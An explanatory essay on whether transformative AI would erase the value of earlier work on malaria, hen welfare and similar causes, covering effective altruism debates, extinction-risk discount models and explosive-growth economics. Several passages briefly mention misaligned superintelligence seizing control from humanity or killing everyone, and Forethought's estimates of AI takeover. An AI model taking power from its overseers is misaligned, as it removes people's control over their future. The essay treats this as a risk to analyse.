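# Would Transformative AI Erase the Gains Made Before It?

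## What it means for a transition to erase earlier gains

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The transition is the period in which it arrives and remakes the economy and institutions. People who expect the transition within a few years or decades disagree about how it will affect work already under way on poverty, disease, farm animals or government. Some of them hold the reset claim, which is that improvements made before the transition will make little or no difference after it. The debate has taken place mostly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money or effort can do the most good. Its donors fund AI safety research, mosquito nets against malaria and animal campaigns, and they have to decide how to divide their money among these causes.

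An advocacy group might pressure a restaurant chain into pledging to buy only cage-free eggs. If the chain keeps its word, its suppliers change their barns, and every year some number of hens have room to walk and spread their wings. The group's donors are counting on many such years. Now suppose transformative AI arrives ten years after the pledge. If it kills everyone, nobody runs egg farms any more and the pledge has no further effect. If it is a benevolent superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) and ends cruel farming everywhere, the hens would have left their cages whether or not the chain had signed. If it makes people enormously rich, the extra cost of a cage-free egg stops mattering to anyone, and the chain might have switched without being pressured. In each case the pledge still gave hens better lives for the ten years before AI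 arrived, and the dispute is about the years after that.

### The three arguments

People usually put these arguments in a sentence or two, which leaves most of the premises out. The extinction version, in full, runs like this:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon, measured against the years over which the project pays off.
2. When it arrives it will kill everyone, or very probably will.
3. The project does not change the chance of that happening.
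4. Most of the project's benefit would have come after the arrival.
5. So most of the project's benefit will never happen.

The qualifier "very probably" matters a lot, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has a reason to discount the later benefits by a tenth, but not to ignore them. Where the danger lasts for many years, it is useful to work with the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event such as extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through thirty years is 74%.

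Human extinction would end the caging of hens along with the pledge to stop it, so the pledge would lose its later benefit because there would be no harm left to relieve. A child saved from malaria by a net, however, would lose decades of life.

The benevolent version needs more premises:

1. The transition will soon produce a superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers meant it to have.
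3. Those goals include ending the problem that the project addresses, or lead to ending it.
4. The superintelligence can end the problem quickly, and neither law, nor lack of factories, nor public resistance holds it up for long.
5. All this is true whatever state the world is in at the start, including its laws, its moral views and the strength of its reform movements.
6. So after the transition a world that had the project looks the same as a world that did not.

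Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, asks why people spend time and money on problems that AI will probably solve, "assuming superintelligence comes aligned with human values". That condition covers the second premise but leaves the third open, because it doesn't specify whose values the AI would be aligned with, or in what form. Most people buy meat and eggs from factory farms. An AI aligned with what people buy might keep the farms running or make them more efficient, while one aligned with people's idealised values, those they would hold with better information and after longer reflection, might close them.

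The fifth premise is stronger still. One way to support it is convergence, the claim that reflection leads different starting values to the same end point. If values don't converge, a campaign that shifts public attitudes to hens before the transition could change what the AI does afterwards, and AI might then make the campaign more valuable.

The growth version leaves out both catastrophe and benevolence:

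1. The transition will soon bring explosive growth, which is growth of world output by about 30% a year or more, and the growth will last.
2. The new wealth will reach those whom the project is for, or people willing to spend it on them.
3. The project does not change how fast the economy grows or who gets the proceeds.
4. Either a gain of fixed size is worth less to someone who has become rich, or wealth makes the problem so cheap to fix that somebody else will fix it.
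5. So the project's gain counts for little after the transition.

At 30% annual growth, output doubles in about 2.6 years and grows tenfold in just under nine. At 3%, doubling takes about 23 years and tenfold growth about 78. The fourth premise offers two routes, which apply to different projects. The first applies to cash gifts, because a hundred dollars matters less to a person whose income has grown tenfold. It does not apply to work to make hens more comfortable, because a hen's comfort is not income and hens do not get richer as the economy grows.

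For hens, the argument has to take the second route. A commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* argues that if the world, or animal donors in particular, will be far wealthier in some number of years, high welfare standards and satisfying meat substitutes will then cost almost nothing. Advocates should therefore, in the commenter's view, "severely discount" any difference their present work makes beyond that date. This assumes that rich people will want to buy what has become cheap.

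### Four things that "erased" can mean

The three arguments involve more than one kind of loss. Sometimes the benefit stops at the transition. The hens lived outside cages until then, but afterwards there are no hens, or no restaurant chain to honour the pledge.

Sometimes the benefit would have come anyway. The hens go on living outside cages, but by then they would have been doing so even without the campaign. The campaign brought the change forward, so its value lies in the extra years that hens spent outside cages.

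A benefit can also be small compared with later wealth even though it continues in full and is still entirely due to the campaign. If the comfort of a million hens is a tiny part of the welfare in a vastly richer world, the hens are no worse off for that. A gain loses value only when its beneficiaries become rich enough that it matters less to them. Claims that earlier gains will look negligible tend to confuse being a small share of total welfare with being worth less to the beneficiary.

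A transition could also make the effect impossible to predict. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), Ben West and Lizka say they think the methods advocates use to get results today will mostly not carry over into a transformed world, so effects after that point should count for about zero unless someone can give a specific reason why they would last. The pledge may still have large effects after the transition, but West and Lizka think advocates cannot tell whether these would be good or bad. The two work mostly on AI, and they hold their conclusions lightly, having written the notes in two or three days for the advocacy group Anima International.

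A single pledge can meet any of these fates, as the discussion of their notes made plain. Lewis Bollard, who funds farm animal work, asked what might have become of a cage-free pledge by McDonald's in 2050, and listed six possibilities:

- no humans with bodies are left
- people remain but eat entirely different food
- people eat much the same food but no longer want McDonald's
- the world changes radically and McDonald's survives
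- artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, turns out to matter about as much as the internet did
- AGI never comes

The pledge is irrelevant in the first three and might well survive in the others. Bollard did not find the first three obviously more likely.

The replies challenged the surviving half of the list. Michael St Jules pointed out that in a very rich world where McDonald's survives, shoppers might pay for cage-free eggs without noticing the cost, so the change would have come anyway. West thought a world where McDonald's had no human workers was already too strange for predictions about pledges to be worth anything. Companies had recently treated a rise of about 40% in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon their pledges, and whatever replaced cages as the most profitable method might be crueller. Michael Dickens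 put 65% on the first possibility, including 50% on everyone being dead, and 15% each on the second and the last. By his figures, the pledge has at most a 20% chance of still mattering in 2050. Another reader thought it more likely than not that AGI's impact is more than ten years away or not so radical. These probabilities are all personal guesses, and much of the disagreement is about them.

None of the four senses involves undoing benefits already received. If a hen spent last year outside a cage, no later event can change that. Toby Crisford made the same point about malaria in reply to Albert: even if AGI is certain to arrive in five years and wipe out every disease, many children will die of malaria before then, and donations could reduce the number. Bed nets wear out after about three years, so they would provide nearly all their protection before the transition unless it came very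 early. But a child who survives benefits for the rest of their life, and extinction ten years from now would cut off most of that benefit.

A project's retained share is the fraction of its expected benefit that remains once the transition is taken into account. Suppose the pledge would otherwise help the same number of hens every year for thirty years. If a transition is certain at the end of year ten and nothing after it counts, the retained share is one third. If the transition has a 10% chance of happening, and all thirty years count otherwise, the expected number of useful years is 28 and the retained share is 93%. The reset claim concerns only the years after the transition, so it can be entirely true of a project that keeps most of its value, provided the project pays off early.

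### Undercutting and outweighing

AI undercuts a project if it makes the project less valuable, whereas work on AI outweighs a project if that work is worth more. Either can be true without the other, and the main disagreement in a public exchange in 2025 was over how much the difference matters.

Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued against the view that the coming of AI makes work in other areas useless. They deliberately left aside whether AI work might be more valuable anyway. A critic agreed that AI leaves a lot of other work about as valuable as before and undercuts some of it, but objected that they had answered the wrong argument. According to the critic, the main reason people give for favouring AI work is that it matters so much more, and if it nearly always outweighs the alternatives, whether AI also undercuts them makes no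 difference.

Clatterbuck agreed that her question would be unimportant if AI never undercut other projects and always outweighed them. But she doubted that these conditions hold in general, and gave two kinds of counterexample. First, there may be very large opportunities in factory farming or climate change where AI will not help much. Second, AI makes some projects more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons do only moderate good today, because lack of knowledge is the main obstacle to making such weapons. If AI supplies the knowledge, the controls will matter much more. The critic had already expressed doubt about this kind of case, arguing that an idea that looked great before anyone thought about AI will seldom look much better afterwards.

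Let V be what a project would be worth if no transition were coming, r its retained share, and A the worth of the best AI work the same money could buy. AI undercuts the project when r is less than 1, and AI work outweighs it when A is greater than r × V. If A is greater than V, undercutting cannot change the choice, which is the critic's point. If A is smaller than V, the choice depends on whether r falls below A/V. In the biological weapons example, r is greater than 1.

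The critic seems right about a donor who can give to anything and is confident that A is very large. Neither side tried to show how often that holds, and many people do not have that much freedom. A foundation whose charter restricts it to animals cannot fund AI safety, but it can choose between a campaign that brings benefits in two years and one that takes twenty, and the retained share may be enough to decide between them. Another reader worried that asking whether your work has become useless makes it easy to carry on with small adjustments, and thought it better to ask whether you could do much more good elsewhere. Clatterbuck accepted that her team risked encouraging the opposite mistake to the one they were attacking.

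### How much people claim

The strongest form of the claim, that other work is useless or nearly so, seems to spread mainly by word of mouth. People have said it at effective altruism conferences, some about their own projects, and so have prospective funders. This is weak evidence of how many people believe it. Albert comes close to it in writing when he says that aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems. But he then argues that catastrophe, totalitarian rule and extinction are more pressing than any reason for working on those problems, which would make other work outweighed rather than useless.

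A more moderate version, raised in the discussion with Clatterbuck's team, puts the loss at 50–90% of a project's expected value. Its proponent noted that even a farm animal project with a retained share of 30% might have to give up a good deal of funding. Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce a project's value. But she would not replace one general rule with a milder one, because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions made now, and either would increase the project's value.

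*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) argues, without giving a percentage, that health and animal projects are unlikely to be the best use of resources if they are not robust to AI reshaping the world over the next ten to fifteen years. It adds that this does not mean everyone should work on AI safety. One reader replied with an estimate that the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that promotes electrical stunning of shrimp before slaughter, would still be half as cost-effective if the world were certain to end in ten years.

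In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill (2025) proposes that the effective altruism movement take on the task of making the transition go well, including neglected questions such as the welfare and character of AI systems. He doesn't want the movement to fade away or return to focusing mainly on global health and animal welfare. His proposal doesn't require the reset claim, because these questions could deserve more people even if a malaria net has lost none of its value.

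West and Lizka accept something close to the reset claim for most animal work, but they don't call the work useless. They advise advocates to count what a project achieves before the world changes, heavily discount anything that takes ten years or more, and keep looking for the rare intervention whose effects might last. A campaign that gets hens out of cages next year easily meets this standard, but advocates of a farming law that would take effect in 2045 would need to explain why anyone would still apply it.

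## Formal models: how a risk of extinction discounts later benefits

When extinction is possible but not certain, analysts usually value a project's later benefits by multiplying each year's benefit by the chance that people are still alive that year, then adding the results.

### The survival formula

If a project would bring a benefit b(t) in year t, and S(t) is the chance that humanity survives to that year, then

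expected value = S(1) × b(1) + S(2) × b(2) + S(3) × b(3) + …

Humanity reaches year t only if it survives every year up to then, so S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ), where each h is the hazard rate for its year. Dividing the sum by its value when every S is 1 gives the project's retained share, accounting only for extinction. The formula assumes that the benefit ends when humanity does and that the project doesn't affect the hazard rate.

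Forecasts of extinction tend to cover a decade or a century, so they must be converted to an annual rate before being used in the formula. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10% and the hazard rate is constant, then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9 and h is about 1.05%. This is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if extinction hasn't already happened. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán converts a 20% risk over a century the same way and gets 0.2229% a year.

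A yearly extinction risk for the next decade doesn't determine the risk in later decades. If the danger ends with the transition to transformative AI, a single 10% risk leaves 90% of a benefit's expected value, whether the benefit is due in eleven years or in a century. If the 10% risk recurs every decade, a benefit due in a century keeps only about 35% of its expected value.

The gap is smaller within a human lifetime. Suppose a bed net saves a child from malaria, and the child would live sixty more years if there were no risk of extinction. With a single 10% risk at the end of year ten, the child can expect 55 of those years, or 92%. With a lasting risk of 10% a decade, the child can expect about 44 years, or 74%.

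The extinction argument is about a one-off danger, the arrival of AI, and gives no reason to expect it to recur in each later decade. Anyone defending the steeper discount has to explain why survivors would remain at risk, perhaps because each new generation of AI systems could attack them.

### What a lasting risk does to the value of survival

Philosophers originally developed these models to work out how valuable it is to reduce existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, built the first model. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, reported Ord's results and extended them. Sittler also goes by the name Adamczewski, and an online bibliography lists the paper as Adamczewski (2017), while later writers call the model the Ord–Adamczewski model.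 David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, developed it further in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

In the simplest version, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and nothing has any value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of value. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

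Suppose an effort cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The gain is f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the initial risk. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, and surviving is worth five centuries of value, counting this one. Halving a 2% risk removes only one point, but surviving is worth fifty centuries. The gain in each case is half a century's value. Thorstad concludes that believing the risk to be high does not strengthen the case for reducing it. If value grows over time, or if the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, a high risk weakens the case.

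Anyone who makes the extinction argument has to apply the same survival chances to every future benefit. At a 10% risk of extinction every decade, humanity has an expected future of only about 94 years. A donor who uses that rate to dismiss the benefits of a school in 2100 can't then count on a million years of civilisation when valuing AI safety research.

The way to avoid this result is to assume that the danger is temporary. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. With a risk of 20% a century during that period and 0.1% a century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, but 0.4 of a century if it lasts twenty.

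Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall, and finds none of them convincing: humanity will become wiser, richer societies will spend more on safety, and people will settle other planets. The argument about richer societies comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad counts it among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that most of the feared dangers come from new technology and that safety research can itself be dangerous. He leaves out a reason that matters a great deal here. AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. His paper therefore does not directly address the view that the arrival of superintelligence is the one great danger and that safety will follow, in which case later benefits are discounted only once.

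Muñoz Morán's extension works in years rather than centuries and lets the hazard rate and the yearly value follow almost any path. In one worked example, the hazard rate is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. The expected future is worth about 5,117 years of a world like ours, and halving the risk for five years adds 28.6 such years. A second dangerous period, centuries after the first, lowers the value of risk reduction by about a fifth in the scenarios Muñoz Morán compares.

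The assumptions about later growth matter far more. For a cut in risk of one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, Muñoz Morán's results range from 0.0005 of a year to about 55,000 years. The low figure comes from assuming constant risk and constant value. The high one comes from assuming a time of perils and value that grows as the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in all directions. The claim that AI safety outweighs other work because the future is so large relies on a figure near the high end of this range.

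### Not knowing the hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and this uncertainty makes the discount smaller than the average rate would imply. If someone considers rates of 0% and 2% a year equally likely, humanity's chance of lasting a century is 100% at the first rate and about 13% at the second. The formula uses the average of these chances, about 57%, which is the same as for a steady rate of 0.57% a year. A known rate of 1%, the average of the two rates, would give a 37% chance. Over two centuries the average chance of survival is 51%, which corresponds to a steady rate of only 0.34% a year.

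The effective rate falls because survival is evidence that humanity is in the safe case. If humanity is still here after a century, the person's credence in the 2% rate should drop from a half to about 12%, and the hazard rate they expect for the next year from 1% to 0.23%, even if the world has become no safer. Ord (2023) shows more generally, in *The Lindy Effect*, that uncertainty about a constant hazard rate is enough on its own for a longer past to predict a longer future.

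The discount on distant benefits therefore depends mostly on the probability a person assigns to a hazard rate near zero. In the example, no benefit loses more than half its value, however late it comes. A pessimist who sees a 10% chance of complete safety would discount a benefit by at most 90%.

How much one learns from survival depends on where the danger comes from. Sittler points out that if a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, account for most of the risk, then a long period of survival suggests that humanity has dealt with them. But if each new invention carries its own danger, surviving one is little evidence that humanity will survive the next. If 500 technologies each carried an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be under 1%. Someone who expects a long series of dangerous AI systems may therefore reject the falling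 rate, but must then defend the claim that the dangers are independent.

### From discounted to negligible

All this supports discounting later benefits somewhat, but the reset claim holds only if the risk of extinction is much higher. To cut a benefit's expected value by 90%, the chance of extinction before it arrives must be about 90%. The table shows the constant hazard rate needed for a cut that large, alongside the share of the benefit that remains if the risk is 10% per decade.

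| Years until the benefit arrives | Share remaining at 10% risk per decade | Yearly hazard rate that removes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 81% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 59% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 35% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 12% | 1.1% |

A future benefit is discounted by the chance of extinction before it is due. For extinction caused by AI, this is the chance that transformative AI arrives by then multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Someone might put the first chance at 60% over the next twenty years and the second at 30%. Assuming extinction follows promptly, that makes an 18% chance of extinction, so a benefit due in twenty years keeps 82% of its value. Thorstad cites the participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100, from all causes, was 19%. That would also leave about four-fifths of the value of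 a benefit due in 2100.

A project as a whole usually keeps a larger share of its value than its latest benefits do. If there is a 90% chance that everyone dies at the end of year ten, the child with sixty years to live can still expect 15 years, a quarter of the original benefit. That is a terrible loss, and it would be a good reason to compare bed nets with other uses of the money. But even under this assumption, which very few people make, the nets would be far from useless.

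### When the discount changes the choice

Suppose a foundation has to choose between two farming reforms, both due to take effect in 25 years. It expects the transition within twenty years and believes there is a 10% chance that nobody will survive it. Each reform loses a tenth of its expected value, so their ranking doesn't change. The ranking would also hold if the risk were 80%, provided that neither reform changes the chance of survival. If the danger ends with the transition, the reforms can even take effect at different times without changing the result, as long as both do so after the transition. But if the danger continues, the later reform loses a larger share of its expected value.

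The factor does not cancel when one project pays off before the danger and the other after it. At a 10% risk, the later benefit has to be about 1.11 times as large as the earlier one to be worth as much. If only 35% of the later benefit remains, it has to be almost three times as large, and if only 10% remains, ten times. So a modest risk should change the choice between projects only when they are close in value, while a high risk is a reason to move a good deal of money towards work that pays off quickly.

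Thorstad makes a similar point by imagining a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, they have a 64% chance of surviving and should work hard to improve it. If it lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining days happy. In that case, early benefits are worth more than even attempts to survive. But this conclusion depends on the danger lasting a long time, and a single transition, even a very risky one, is more like the weekend.

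Discounting for extinction risk doesn't imply that people who live later matter less. Economists sometimes discount future benefits just because they are in the future, which they call pure time preference, and many philosophers think this is indefensible. Thorstad notes that a high risk of extinction can have much of the same effect without pure time preference, since later benefits are then discounted only because they may never happen. A charity could add the hazard rate to any discount it already uses for other kinds of uncertainty.

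### Cutting the risk or improving what survives

The projects considered so far do not change the hazard rate. A donor may also want to know whether to spend money on lowering the risk or on making the world better for those who survive. For a one-off danger, let S be the chance of survival and Q the value of the future if humanity survives. The expected value is then S × Q, so a 1% relative increase in either S or Q raises it by 1%.

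At a 10% risk of extinction, the chance of survival S is 0.9, so a 1% rise in S is 0.9 percentage points. Making the surviving future 1% better is therefore worth as much as cutting the risk from 10% to 9.1%. At a 50% risk, the same improvement is worth as much as cutting the risk to 49.5%. The most that risk reduction can achieve at a 10% risk is to raise S from 0.9 to 1, a gain of about 11%, so making the surviving future 12% better would be worth more than eliminating the risk.

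Other writers divide the problem similarly. In a forum comment, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill describes the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration, and says that people can try to raise either. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, which lets him compare reducing existential risk with improving the values that guide humanity, or with speeding up progress.

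The 1% in this comparison is 1% of everything that happens after the transition, and hardly any ordinary project comes near that. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, lists four things that decide how much a lasting improvement is worth:

- how much better the improved state is
- how far anyone can raise the chance of reaching it
- how long it would last once reached
- how long the world would have stayed in the worse state without it

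A reform that survives the transition unchanged can still fail on the last point, because others might have introduced it a few years later.

The value of an improvement depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose we extend Muñoz Morán's example with an improvement that makes the whole world 1% better for the next fifty years and then disappears. It would add a little under half a year of value, about 0.01% of the total. Halving the risk of extinction for five years would add about sixty times as much, but Muñoz Morán chose that halving only as an illustration and regards a cut of one ten-thousandth as more realistic. The smaller cut, also for five years, would add about two days of value, as much as making the world 0.012% better for fifty years. Risk reduction has the advantage in this example because the assumed cut is so large. A small cut would regain that advantage if value grew steeply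 over time, since survival would then protect much more than fifty good years.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes the comparison for AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. It distinguishes takeover impact, which is the reduction in the chance of takeover times the value of a future without one, from trajectory impact, which is the improvement in that future's value times the chance of avoiding takeover. These correspond to the gains from raising S and from raising Q in S × Q, with takeover in place of extinction.

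Forethought then asks how the two depend on when AI research becomes fully automated. The note gives two people's estimates of Q, where 1 means a future that avoids extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of reflection or cooperation. One person puts Q at 0.21 if automation comes by the end of 2027, 0.27 if by 2035 and 0.14 if by 2045. The other puts it at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. By these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both warn that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

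The value of work to improve a future without takeover depends on S instead. Forethought expects the chance of avoiding takeover to be higher if automation comes later, so it tentatively advises people doing this work to concentrate on scenarios more than ten years away. The same discount applies to a bed net or a farming law, because a benefit that needs a good transition is worth more where one is more likely.

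Even on the higher set of scores, the surviving future is only 0.27 as good as the best one. It could in principle become almost four times as good, while removing a 10% risk of extinction adds only 11%. The fourfold figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how much anyone can achieve with a given sum. Forethought also has large improvements in mind, such as preventing a coup, and a project that cures one disease would barely change the future's score.

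### Humans without control, and animals without humans

The models above treat a catastrophe as the end of all value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case where that assumption fails, in which a misaligned superintelligence takes power from humanity but keeps humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. This counts as an existential catastrophe even though humans do not go extinct. For the same reason, MacAskill warns that a 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival.

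A project's retained share can depend heavily on whether humans survive a catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and humans survive without control in half of these cases. A child saved from malaria might still be alive, though perhaps with a much worse life. If such a life keeps half its value, the retained share is 92.5% rather than 90%. At an 80% risk, the same assumptions give 40% rather than 20%. Using an estimate of existential risk directly in the survival formula therefore discounts some benefits too heavily. It could be right for a constitutional reform, which might have no value once humans had lost power.

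Wild animals complicate matters further because they could outlive humanity. If people wiped out a painful parasite across a continent, its former hosts might keep benefiting for as long as their species lasted. Muñoz Morán leaves non-human sentience and futures with negative value to later work, but Sittler's formula allows the average life to have negative value, in which case a higher chance of survival makes the total worse.

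In the formula, S should therefore be the chance that both the beneficiary and the improvement still exist. For wild animals, that chance depends on how humanity dies out. An engineered pandemic that killed only people might preserve nearly all of the benefit, whereas an AI that covered the land with factories and solar panels could wipe out the animals and the benefit with them.

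## Formal models: when AI makes growth explosive

The growth version of the reset claim requires the world economy to grow about ten times faster than it does now. Over twenty years, growth of 3% a year, roughly the average since 1900, multiplies output by 1.8, while growth of 30% a year multiplies it by about 190. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) uses the same threshold but measures the rise from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

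No large economy has kept up anything close to this. China's output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, while it was catching up with richer countries. The case for explosive growth therefore rests on models, and on whether AI would change the assumptions that keep their growth steady.

### Why growth doesn't explode today

In a standard model, output depends on technology, workers and machines:

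Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, and K is capital, which means machines, buildings and other equipment. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu set it at 0.7. If workers and capital both double, output doubles, because a second copy of every factory makes as much as the first. If capital alone doubles, output rises by only 23%. In Davidson's example, people get more done at first as they are given more laptops, but eventually nobody is left to use another one.

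Technology improves through research, and a second equation describes how fast:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^φ

R is research spending and c is a constant. λ measures how much faster technology improves when research spending rises, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, using estimates for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research spending eventually leaves technology about 25% better than it would otherwise be.

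Suppose an economy with a fixed number of workers doubles both its capital and its research. Output rises by a factor of 1.23 × 1.25, or about 1.54. The economy has doubled its spending but has only 54% more output to pay for the next round, so the feedback fades.

More workers would strengthen the feedback, but money can't buy workers the way it buys machines. Davidson argues that for most of history it could, in effect, because more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. World economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. From about 1880, however, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth stopped accelerating.

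Some forecasters extend the older trend. David Roodman's model, fitted to ten thousand years of data, gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson thinks such forecasts should not be trusted by default, because they assume that higher output still leads to a larger population. The ancient data are also poor, and many economic historians see one large jump around the industrial revolution rather than the smooth acceleration in Roodman's model.

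### Machines that replace workers

Now suppose AI, with robots where necessary, can do any job a person can. Money buys workers again, and K can include them:

Y = A × K^β

The exponent β measures how much output grows when the economy increases every input that money can buy. If doubling the AI workers and their equipment doubles output, β is 1. Doubling research as well multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Output then grows proportionally more than the inputs, so reinvesting it makes growth accelerate.

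Erdil and Besiroglu show that this happens whenever β + λ/φ is greater than 1. With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to exceed 0.68. In the economy with a fixed workforce, β is only 0.3, so the sum is 0.62. When the sum is above 1, the equations, taken literally, imply that output becomes infinite on a definite date. Davidson replies that any model applies only within limits, and that this one could still be informative until the economy reached physical limits.

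The feedback runs partly through machines that make more machines and partly through machines that do research. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, find that automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating research might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. Most of the disagreement is about whether automation would spread that fast.

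Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could explode without any new ideas. In this version technology stays fixed and the economy invests part of its output in AI workers and the rest in ordinary capital. Let s be the share of output that it saves and c̄ the cost of an AI system that does one person's work. Ignoring wear and tear, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c̄ ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They estimate c̄ from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, hardware to match it cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices. A saving rate of 20%, which is normal for a Western country, would then be enough for explosive growth.

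If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates they cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth in the same model is only about 6% a year. Computing prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take about eight. But the calculation leaves out robots, and an industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000. It also ignores how much chip prices would rise if everyone tried to buy AI workers at once. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. So the model describes an economy that has already built many more chips, and the time needed to build them could delay the transition.

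Both papers treat explosive growth as far from certain. Davidson puts its probability this century above 10%. He gets this by multiplying a more than 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time by a more than one in three chance that explosive growth follows. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

### A simulation of the whole loop

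Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy with these mechanisms. Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for software quality. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers the economy can run. Those workers raise output, and part of the output goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest at each stage to maximize the value of a typical household's consumption over time.

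Epoch AI found growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year during the period of automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI does somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They also added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI did 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

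Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that some of the results are hard to believe. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. It also has the planner investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. They suggest several reasons why real investors spend so much less, but can't identify the main one. This gap in spending weakens the model's predicted growth rates as well as its dates. Growth at any given level of automation depends on how fast automation is advancing, and in the model it advances quickly because the planner spends so heavily.

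GATE also assumes that AI can replace workers in every task without robots or other special equipment. However, it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including that progress would make growth faster.

### The slowest task sets the limit

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that each of us has about 100 million times more transistors on the desk than people had in the 1970s, yet our productivity has not grown on anything like the same scale. He explains this by "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which one.

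To model this, economists divide output into tasks that complement one another. With two groups of tasks, the production function is

Y = (w₁ × Y₁^ρ + w₂ × Y₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each kind of task the economy performs, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that add to 1. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one kind of task makes up for less of the other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and no amount of one kind can make up for having none of the other.

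Take σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1, and suppose AI can do tasks with a total weight of 0.9. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.9/Y₁ + 0.1/Y₂)

Both amounts start at 1, so output is 1. If AI increases the supply of the first group of tasks tenfold, output rises to 5.3, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 9.2. Even an infinite supply would raise output only to 10, because the supply of the remaining tenth of tasks has not changed.

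In that calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that these workers, and any other resources that automation frees, move to the remaining tasks. If the remaining tenth of tasks then has ten times the resources, output rises another tenfold, to 100 times its starting level. A hundredfold rise over ten years means growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it means less than 10% a year.

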